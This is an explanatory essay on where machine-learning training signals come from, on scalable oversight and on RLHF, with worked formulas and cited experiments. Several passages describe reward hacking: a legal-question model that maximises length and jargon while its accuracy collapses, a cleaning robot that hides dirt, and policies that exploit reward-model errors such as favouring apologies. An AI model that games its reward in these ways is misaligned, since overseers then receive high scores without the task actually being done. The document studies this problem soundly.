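# Training signals in machine learning and the limits of human feedback

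## What a training signal is and where it comes from

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing down the rules for the task. A programmer sets up a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a procedure that changes those numbers until the function does the task well. The procedure changes them using a measure of how well the model is doing, called the training signal. This signal can come from a correct answer attached to an example, the score of an attempt at a game, or the next word in a piece of text.

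For many useful tasks, the training signal has come from people. Their judgements are slow and expensive to collect and become less reliable as the tasks get harder, so much research since the mid-2010s has tried to extend human judgement or replace it.

### How a signal changes a model

Researchers call a model's adjustable numbers parameters, or weights. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as adjusting those strengths when the model makes mistakes.

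In each round of training, the model produces an output from an input, and a scoring rule turns that output into a single number, the score. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would improve the score, and the training procedure moves each parameter slightly in that direction. A setting called the learning rate fixes the size of the step, as the tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) explains. The process repeats with new inputs, often millions of times. Apart from the choice of inputs, the score is more or less the only source of information about what the designer wants.

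Training takes two basic forms, which differ in what the score is. In supervised learning, every example comes with a label, meaning a correct answer or a judgement attached to that one example. The procedure tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x_i is the i-th of N examples, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output for it, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Suppose somebody has labelled a picture of a handwritten digit "7", and the model gives "7" a probability of 20%. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which here is 1.61. If later rounds of training raise the probability to 60%, the penalty falls to 0.51, and at 100% it would be zero.

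The first and longest stage of building a language model fits the same formula. The example is a stretch of text, and the label is the word that follows it. The text's author supplied that label unintentionally.

Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to compare with. The model makes an attempt and receives a reward, a number that scores the attempt. People in this field call the model a policy, because they think of it as something that chooses actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the aim as a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

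$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the policy takes there, and R is the reward function. The 𝔼 means an average over many attempts, since chance affects both the actions and their results. In the board game Go, a designer can set R to zero for every move before the last, and to one on the last move for a win.

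After a batch of attempts, the adjustment step makes actions that led to high total reward more likely and actions that led to low total reward less likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives this rule from the formula for expected reward. Unlike a label in supervised learning, which gives the right answer, a reward only rates what the policy tried, so the policy has to find something fairly good by chance before training can reinforce it. But a reward can work even when nobody knows the best answer. For example, no one could write out the perfect move for every position in Go, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won.

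### Who or what produces the signal

In both formulas the signal is given. The label y_i comes with x_i, and R is a function that somebody has already defined. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then both at the AI company OpenAI, pointed out that machine learning theory usually assumes a signal and studies how to learn from it, but in practice the signal "has to come from somewhere". They argued that a system cannot learn a task without a signal and may learn to do something its designers never intended if the signal is wrong.

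*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the research paper behind that post, proposes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a large task from people's work on its pieces. The paper opens with a table that sorts tasks by where their signal could come from and which form of learning they require.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
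|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute. If the task is to learn how a data structure behaves, an ordinary program can generate as many examples with correct answers as needed. If the task is to win a game, the rules determine the result. These signals cost almost nothing per example.

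The middle column lists tasks that need human input. Someone has to say what a photograph shows before a model can learn to classify photographs. In the driving example, "well" is in quotation marks because it covers more than a program can easily measure. A program can register a collision or a missed turn, but a passenger's idea of good driving also includes smoothness and consideration for others, which are easy to notice but hard to write down as a formula.

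The heading "Beyond human" covers tasks for which neither of the other two sources can provide a training signal, so it does not name a source itself. Christiano and colleagues also put economic policy and the security of a large computer network under this heading, because a single person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of what is going on to judge how well a machine does them. Long-term prediction is a little different because the correct label will exist, but only after the predicted events have happened.

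In 2018 most practice fell into two of the six cells, supervised learning from human labels and reinforcement learning with a scripted reward. Researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from a human signal, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the right-hand column. Reinforcement learning from a human signal has since become common. Bengio and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning that developers use to refine general-purpose models after initial training. The other kind uses verifiable rewards, which a program can compute, and suits tasks such as mathematics and coding.

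### Demonstrating and judging

A person can supply a signal by doing the task or by judging someone else's attempt at it. In a demonstration, the person produces the behaviour and the model learns to copy it. Christiano and colleagues count labelling an image as a demonstration, along with steering a robot by remote control, because the labeller performs the task the model is to learn. The person's action serves as y in the loss formula.

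In a judgement, a person scores the model's attempt or says which of two attempts is better. This judgement replaces R. Because people can't judge every attempt, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the person would say.

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, and a model that copies faithfully will end up roughly as good as the demonstrator. A judge only has to recognise a good result, which is often much easier. Many people who could never write a good joke can recognise one, for example. Training on judgements can therefore make a model better at the task than the judge, but it cannot be relied on to improve the model further once the judge can no longer tell better results from worse ones. A choice between two attempts also provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration provides a whole worked answer.

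### The transit system

Suppose a city wants a model to design its bus network. Planners can demonstrate by drawing networks, and a model trained on their drawings would learn to draw as they do, including any blind spots they share. The city could instead show planners two designs and ask which is better, but Christiano and colleagues warn that human judgements "may be very far from optimal". *AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026) describes how a route extension that looks useful on its own street can duplicate another route or create a bottleneck where passengers change buses. It estimates that there are about 10^82 possible sets of routes for a 16-route network in the US city of Bloomington. A planner can soundly judge a single route, but the merit of the whole network depends on more interactions than anyone can hold in mind at once.

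The remaining option is to wait and see how the network turns out. Christiano and colleagues put the delay at ten years for each new data point, which is hopeless because training needs so many of them. Poudel and colleagues trained their route designer for about a million steps. A complete network takes at most 208 steps, one for each stop added, so training went through at least roughly 4,800 networks. A city that built that many one after another, waiting ten years each time, would need about 48,000 years.

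They used a simulator instead. The policy builds a network, the simulator runs about 2.7 hours of morning traffic through it, and a formula turns the result into a reward. The formula weights the share of travel demand the network can reach by 60 and the share of trips it serves by 45. It subtracts for waiting, riding time, overlapping routes and the number of buses, and adds for how full the buses are.

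This moves the transit system from the right-hand column of the 2018 table to the left, and by the simulator's measures it works. With 30% of travel demand assigned to buses, the learned network served 54.6% of potential passengers, against 42.8% for the city's actual routes. But Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward leaves out equity, accessibility, reliability and budget, and that the agency had wider aims of this sort when it drew its routes. The comparison therefore judges those routes by a narrower goal than the agency's own. The reward also still depends on human judgement, because somebody had to choose 60 and 45, and Poudel and colleagues invite planners with other goals to choose differently.

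### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The simulated morning is a proxy for ten years of city life. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. It is useful because the two usually go together among the networks, essays or programs that people ordinarily produce. But training searches hard for whatever scores highest, and it can arrive at very different outputs, for which the connection no longer holds. Christiano and colleagues quote the usual statement of this problem, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

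The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the idea more exact. Here r\*(x, y) is how good output y really is as a response to input x, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy's score. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from r\*. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise r̃ while r\* gets worse, so the model scores well without doing the task. Almost any proxy will misrank some outputs, but it may still work well if training never reaches them. The risk of reward hacking therefore depends on how hard the model is trained as well as on how good the proxy is.

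In a small experiment reported in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, but the reward for length kept increasing beyond the maximum response length, so most responses were cut off before they reached the answer.

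The drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because random guessing would score 50% and the model had little legal skill to lose. Sahoo and Shenk also chose a proxy that was bound to fail. Their experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show how often carefully designed rewards fail in the same way.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

One response to a bad proxy is to go back to what it stood in for, which in most of these cases is a person's considered opinion. Research on how to get more use out of that opinion is called scalable oversight, a term with two common definitions.

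*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes scalable oversight as the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when access to the true objective is limited. Its example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No user will do that for every training attempt, so the designers rely on easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the dirt. The paper's main suggestion is to give the system its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, and have it learn which easily checked signs predict that reward and under what conditions.

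*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2016 paper but defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In its example, a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has read, mixed with outdated and debunked material. People without medical training have to get reliable advice from it with no doctor to ask.

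The 2016 definition is about quantity. A user who inspects the office for a few hours will judge it correctly, but such inspections are scarce. The 2022 definition is about accuracy, because the supervisor may still be wrong however long they look. In practice, collecting more judgements solves only the first problem. Averaging more verdicts brings the result closer to the truth if a judge's errors are random, but it does not remove a bias that all the verdicts share.

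The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to the same two difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. The two overlap, since a hurried judge makes mistakes that a patient one would not. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. But they are writing about engineers who review AI-written code and experiments, and the two problems could arise in a different order for people who supply training signals.

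Both shortages affect the transit system. A panel of engineers might judge one network carefully after a month of study, but they could not do this 4,800 times. Even after that month, they also would not know where people will be living and working in ten years.

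## Does every system that performs a task need its own signal?

A shortage of good judgements matters only if systems cannot learn without them. In their 2018 post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei claimed that a system needs a training signal for any task it is to learn. The argument behind the claim runs roughly like this:

1. A learned system can do only what its training selected for.
2. Training selects by means of a signal.
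3. So a system cannot learn a task for which there is no signal.
4. For the same reason, a system that gets the wrong signal learns the wrong thing.

Step 3 has at least three readings. It could mean that every task needs its own signal, so that no one can build a translation system without scoring translations. It could mean only that every trained system needs some signal. Or it could mean that anyone who uses a system needs a way to tell whether it works. A writer can easily argue for the second reading, which is weaker, and then assume the first.

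The argument applies only to learned systems. A hand-written sorting program needs no training signal because the programmer specified how to sort. Language models are a harder case because they learn, yet they perform many tasks for which nobody labelled examples.

### Predicting the next word

Take a line that might appear in an old schoolbook: "seven and five make twelve". A training program shows the model the first two words, and the model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program then looks up the word that actually comes next, charges a penalty that depends on the probability the model gave it, and moves one word along. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Over a text of T words the loss is

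$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where w_t is the word at position t and p_θ is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. This is the supervised loss again, with one label for every word of the text and no annotator to pay.

Here are made-up figures for the last three words of the schoolbook line, for a model that cannot add and one that can:

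| Next word | Probability (cannot add) | Penalty | Probability (can add) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
| make | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 |
| twelve | 5% | 3.00 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Average | | 2.30 | | 1.32 |

When a model predicts the line "five plus seven is twelve", skill at arithmetic doesn't help with "five", since the author could have picked almost any number. It does help with "twelve", which follows from the words before it. A model that meets thousands of different sums can therefore reduce its loss by learning to add, even though nobody labeled the line as an addition exercise. Similarly, the ability to translate lowers a model's loss on a phrasebook, and the ability to follow a derivation lowers its loss on a physics text.

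So the text contains a signal that bears on addition, although nobody built one for that purpose. Step 3 does not account for this possibility. In step 1, "selected for" can mean either that the designers aimed at a skill or only that the skill helped the score. The per-task reading depends on the first, narrower meaning.

### Tasks that nobody labelled

In February 2019, less than four months after Christiano and Amodei's post, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a next-word predictor that could do rudimentary translation, question answering and summarisation with no training specific to those tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was a more serious test. It evaluated GPT-2's successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on more than two dozen existing collections of language tasks and several new ones. In the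 few-shot setting, the prompt contained worked examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. These examples show the model which task the user has in mind, but they aren't a training signal, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

On 2,000 random problems of each kind, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers also looked like failed calculations, with mistakes such as a forgotten carry. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right, so the signal in the text was not enough by itself and model size mattered a good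 deal.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task or only helps it recognise one from its training. Translation must have appeared in GPT-3's training data. Their best evidence that the model can learn a newer task from a prompt comes from artificial puzzles, such as recovering a word after a random punctuation mark or space has been inserted between all its letters. GPT-3 solved about 8% of these from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% with the full set of examples. It never learned to reverse the letters of a word, although that task looks no harder to a person.

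A cleaner test removes the task from the training text altogether. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers, and gave them Python programming problems. The prompt contained a few example functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of them. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

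All the correct programs were single lines or small edits to the examples, and models of the same design did far better after training on the web. Some later text had also leaked into the collection, since the largest model knew a little about the Second World War, but the leak is unlikely to have included much Python. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes training a similar model on still older text and testing whether such cut-offs hold. Using the next-word penalty as a measure of surprise, the paper found that surprise was higher for events after historical models' cut-off dates, while an ordinary modern model showed no such change. The Python result shows only slight ability, but that is enough to refute the claim that every task needs its own signal.

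### What the text leaves open

A defender of the original claim can reply that people wrote all this text. Somebody did the sums in the schoolbook and somebody translated the phrasebook, so the model still learns from human demonstrations, though people made them for other reasons. This seems right, and it means that next-word prediction mainly made human demonstrations easier to obtain, rather than changing their source. The limits of demonstration, which the bus planners' drawings illustrated, therefore apply to text as well.

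One such limit is that a text rarely shows which of several possible continuations a user would want. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that has only been trained to predict the next word. Given a quiz question, it may continue with more quiz questions, because that is what usually follows one in print. Brown and colleagues saw a related weakness in their own objective, which weights every word equally, regardless of how important it is to predict.

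*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) shows the same thing with a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors, wrote the story.

The contractors had worked almost entirely in English. French and computer code made up a tiny part of the data, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. This counts against step 1 even in its looser sense, because hardly any of the training had scored the model on such requests. Plausibly, GPT-3 could already write French stories, and training in English changed how it responded to requests in any language. But the evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues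 picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that the model often answered in English anyway.

Their work also complicates step 4. They call next-word prediction "misaligned" with what users want, so the argument is right that GPT-3 had learned from the wrong signal, and it wrote story requests when a user wanted a story. But the same signal had also taught it its French. A model can learn the right abilities from a wrong signal and use them for the wrong thing, in which case a comparatively small amount of further training may be enough to redirect them. The new signal can bring errors of its own. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about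 what one knows, and the contractors then rewarded hedging.

The other limit concerns quality. Suppose that 30% of the writers who answer some question get it right and 70% repeat a popular mistake. If the model gives the right answer probability p, its average penalty on this question is

$$-0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave the right answer 99% of the time would pay 3.23. Training would push it back towards the mistake, because the aim is to match what people write. GPT-3 came close to that aim for short news articles: readers who had to tell its articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

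A model can still beat the people it copies. If 40% of writers are right and the others scatter over many different wrong answers, a user who always takes the model's most probable answer will be right every time. A model also draws on far more writers than any one person has read. GPT-3 scored 65.2% on a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance test, against an average of 57% for applicants. But imitation puts no pressure on the model to keep improving once it matches the text. For example, no planner has drawn the best possible bus network, and the next-word penalty would not favour it over the networks that planners have drawn.

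### What later training adds

Developers call the next-word prediction stage pretraining, the model it produces a base model, and all later training post-training. Many researchers have recently studied how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks the answers. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

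The arithmetic makes this less strange. A model that solves a problem with probability q on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

so a 1% chance per try becomes 72% over 128 tries. If training raises one problem from 1% to 60% and lets another slip from 1% to zero, the average for a single attempt goes up while the number of problems within reach goes down. Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid argument.

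In these experiments, the reward mostly made rare successes common. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examines what happens when there are no successes to start from. Qu taught three small language models two operations on a five-digit string: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. But none of them solved any of 150 test problems that chained two to four operations and included both kinds, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

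After reinforcement learning on such chains, two of the three models still scored zero because of how the update rule works. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the rule, which adjusts the model according to how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the reward gives the model no direction in which to change. The third model rose to 48%. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before this training, which was apparently enough to build on. For one of the models that had scored zero, 100 worked examples of mixed chains raised success to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

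These were models of under two billion parameters on a toy task, but the result shows that a system can have a signal for a task and still fail to learn it. The two failing models had a perfectly accurate signal for this task, and they learned nothing from it because they never did anything it could reward.

Researchers disagree about how far post-training can take a model beyond its base capabilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) is more moderate. It argues that a short stage of post-training cannot supply missing basic skills in retrieval and reasoning, and that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing capabilities, though a prolonged run can expand them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models that do better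 over many attempts generally also do better after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with either view.

The strong view looks overstated. Qu's third model, which already had both operations but had hardly ever combined them, went from no observed successes on the test problems to solving about half. Yue and colleagues were describing the training runs available in 2025, and they name longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to get past the limit they found.

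### Games against oneself

Board games suggest that a reward can do more than refine what a system has learned by imitation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go without studying human games. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself.

In expert iteration, a neural network takes a position and suggests promising moves. A search program then explores what might follow from each one and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network to suggest the move that the search chose and to predict who will win. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The network learns from the search and no person labels any moves, so its improvement doesn't have to stop at human level.

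Self-play supplies the opponents and positions, but for the cycle to work, someone still has to program a test for who won. Christiano and colleagues point out that the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, which in Go is the result under the rules. Without that result, the search would have no basis for choosing between lines of play, and the network would learn to copy arbitrary choices.

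Games also avoid the problem that stopped two of Qu's models. When two beginners play each other, however badly, one of them normally wins, so there is something to reinforce from the start. The opponent improves along with the player, so the games stay close enough to be informative. By contrast, a weak model can fail a hard mathematics problem every time, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

Most tasks have no equivalent of a game's final score. No rule determines which of two bus networks is better, for example, so the designers would again need a formula or a judge. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can invent its own practice tasks but cannot learn from them unless something can evaluate the outcome. They add that game results and other automatic rewards may still depend on rules or environments that people made. AlphaGo Zero needed little human input, but that input included the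 definition of success.

### The claim that is left

A system does not need a separate signal for each task it performs. GPT-3 learned to add through next-word prediction, and a model trained on text from before 1931 wrote a few lines of Python. Every trained system does need some signal, including those trained by next-word prediction or self-play, but this is close to a definition of training and does not help identify which signal will work.

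A deployed system can work well without anyone knowing that it does, but a check gives people a reason to rely on it, and each task needs its own check. Brown and colleagues could report 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition because they had 2,000 sums with known answers. Ouyang and colleagues had no such measurement for French, so a customer who wanted French answers in 2022 had only a few chosen examples to go on. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between post-training and tests until a model meets its specifications, which requires tests that can show whether it does. Testing takes far fewer judgements than training, but those judgements have to be at least as accurate.

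Christiano and Amodei's claim is therefore too broad, though it remains mostly right for hard tasks. A model can learn a task as a by-product of learning something else. But to train it deliberately to do that task well, and to keep it improving past the people whose work it learned from, developers need a signal that ranks better attempts above worse ones. That signal can apply to the task itself or to easier tasks from which the learning carries over. The model must also succeed often enough that there are good attempts to reward.

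## How human judgements are turned into a reward

When no program can rank one attempt above another, a person often can. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a limited number of such judgements into a reward by way of a reward model. For a language model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Once there are enough of these choices, developers train the reward model to predict them.
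4. The language model, now the policy, trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as.
5. The improved policy writes new answers, people compare those, and the cycle repeats.

The starting model has usually had some training on human demonstrations already, so its answers are good enough to be worth comparing.

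### From choices to scores

Step 2 asks for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found, people are much more consistent when they compare two attempts than when they score one. The reward model still has to give each answer a score of its own, so developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

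$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_1 and y_2 are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y_1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

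Training looks for the scores that best predict the choices people made, by minimising this loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

φ stands for the reward model's parameters, D is the collection of human comparisons, y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The 𝔼 means an average over D.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first answer with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks the other answer, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training will push the two scores towards each other.

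Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the gap between them matters. The zero point is therefore a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it at the average score of the human-written summaries in its dataset.

The gap in reward between two answers reflects how reliably people choose one over the other. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. A small flaw that everybody notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a serious flaw that half of them miss. People occasionally slip even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that 10% of choices were random, however large the gap.

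### The penalty for drifting

In step 4 the policy tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

θ stands for the policy's parameters, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, which stays fixed. The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. An answer that the reward model scores at 2 is then worth 1.77.

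The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse into a single type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Why this saves labels

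A person's choice covers one pair of attempts, but a trained reward model can score as many attempts as the developers' computing power allows. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their systems' interactions with the environment. In one driving game, they used about 1,300 comparisons to guide a policy's training over 4 million frames of play. They estimated that using a separate reward model reduced the human input needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

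A reward model saves human effort only if it generalises. It has to give sensible scores to attempts that nobody has compared, and it can do that only if they resemble attempts that people have compared.

### Backflips, summaries and instructions

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight robotics tasks, training with a reward learned from 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training with the real one. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies learned a good deal on most of them but never cleared the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

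These tasks already had a programmed reward, which was used to check the results. In another task, which had no programmed reward, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how untrained labellers would do, but no one had to write a formula for a backflip. A later paper, *Preference Transformer* (2023), produced a double backflip from 300 comparisons. This required a reward model that took a whole stretch of movement as input, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

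Step 5 also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, a policy for the tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of good play from the early clips.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using Reddit posts that their writers had summarised. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the RLHF models by about five percentage points, but labellers still preferred the summaries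 of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

The researchers put much of their effort into getting reliable judgements from the labellers. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

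InstructGPT applied the same method to whatever customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations to produce the starting model, 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the reinforcement learning. To collect comparisons faster, they had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but these are far from independent. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training data too closely to do well on new comparisons.

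Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests fell, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning.

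The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, if labellers err independently, even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeller's choice at most about 84% of the time. The reward models matched the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the models had learned preferences the group shared, but OpenAI had chosen and instructed everyone in that group. Ouyang and colleagues say that the training aligns GPT-3 with these people's stated preferences, not with human values more broadly.

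### Over-optimisation

A reward model that is right 70% of the time makes many errors that training can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a case from 2026 in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the general pattern in 2020. As they trained policies harder against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

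This is Goodhart's law applied to a learned proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical treatment of the subject, points out that good predictions on the answers in the training data do not guarantee good predictions on the different answers that an optimised policy produces.

To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

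They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

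The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt, where the gold score is 0.8 above the starting point. With 22,000 answers per prompt, d is 3 and the gain has shrunk to 0.6, although the proxy's score has kept rising.

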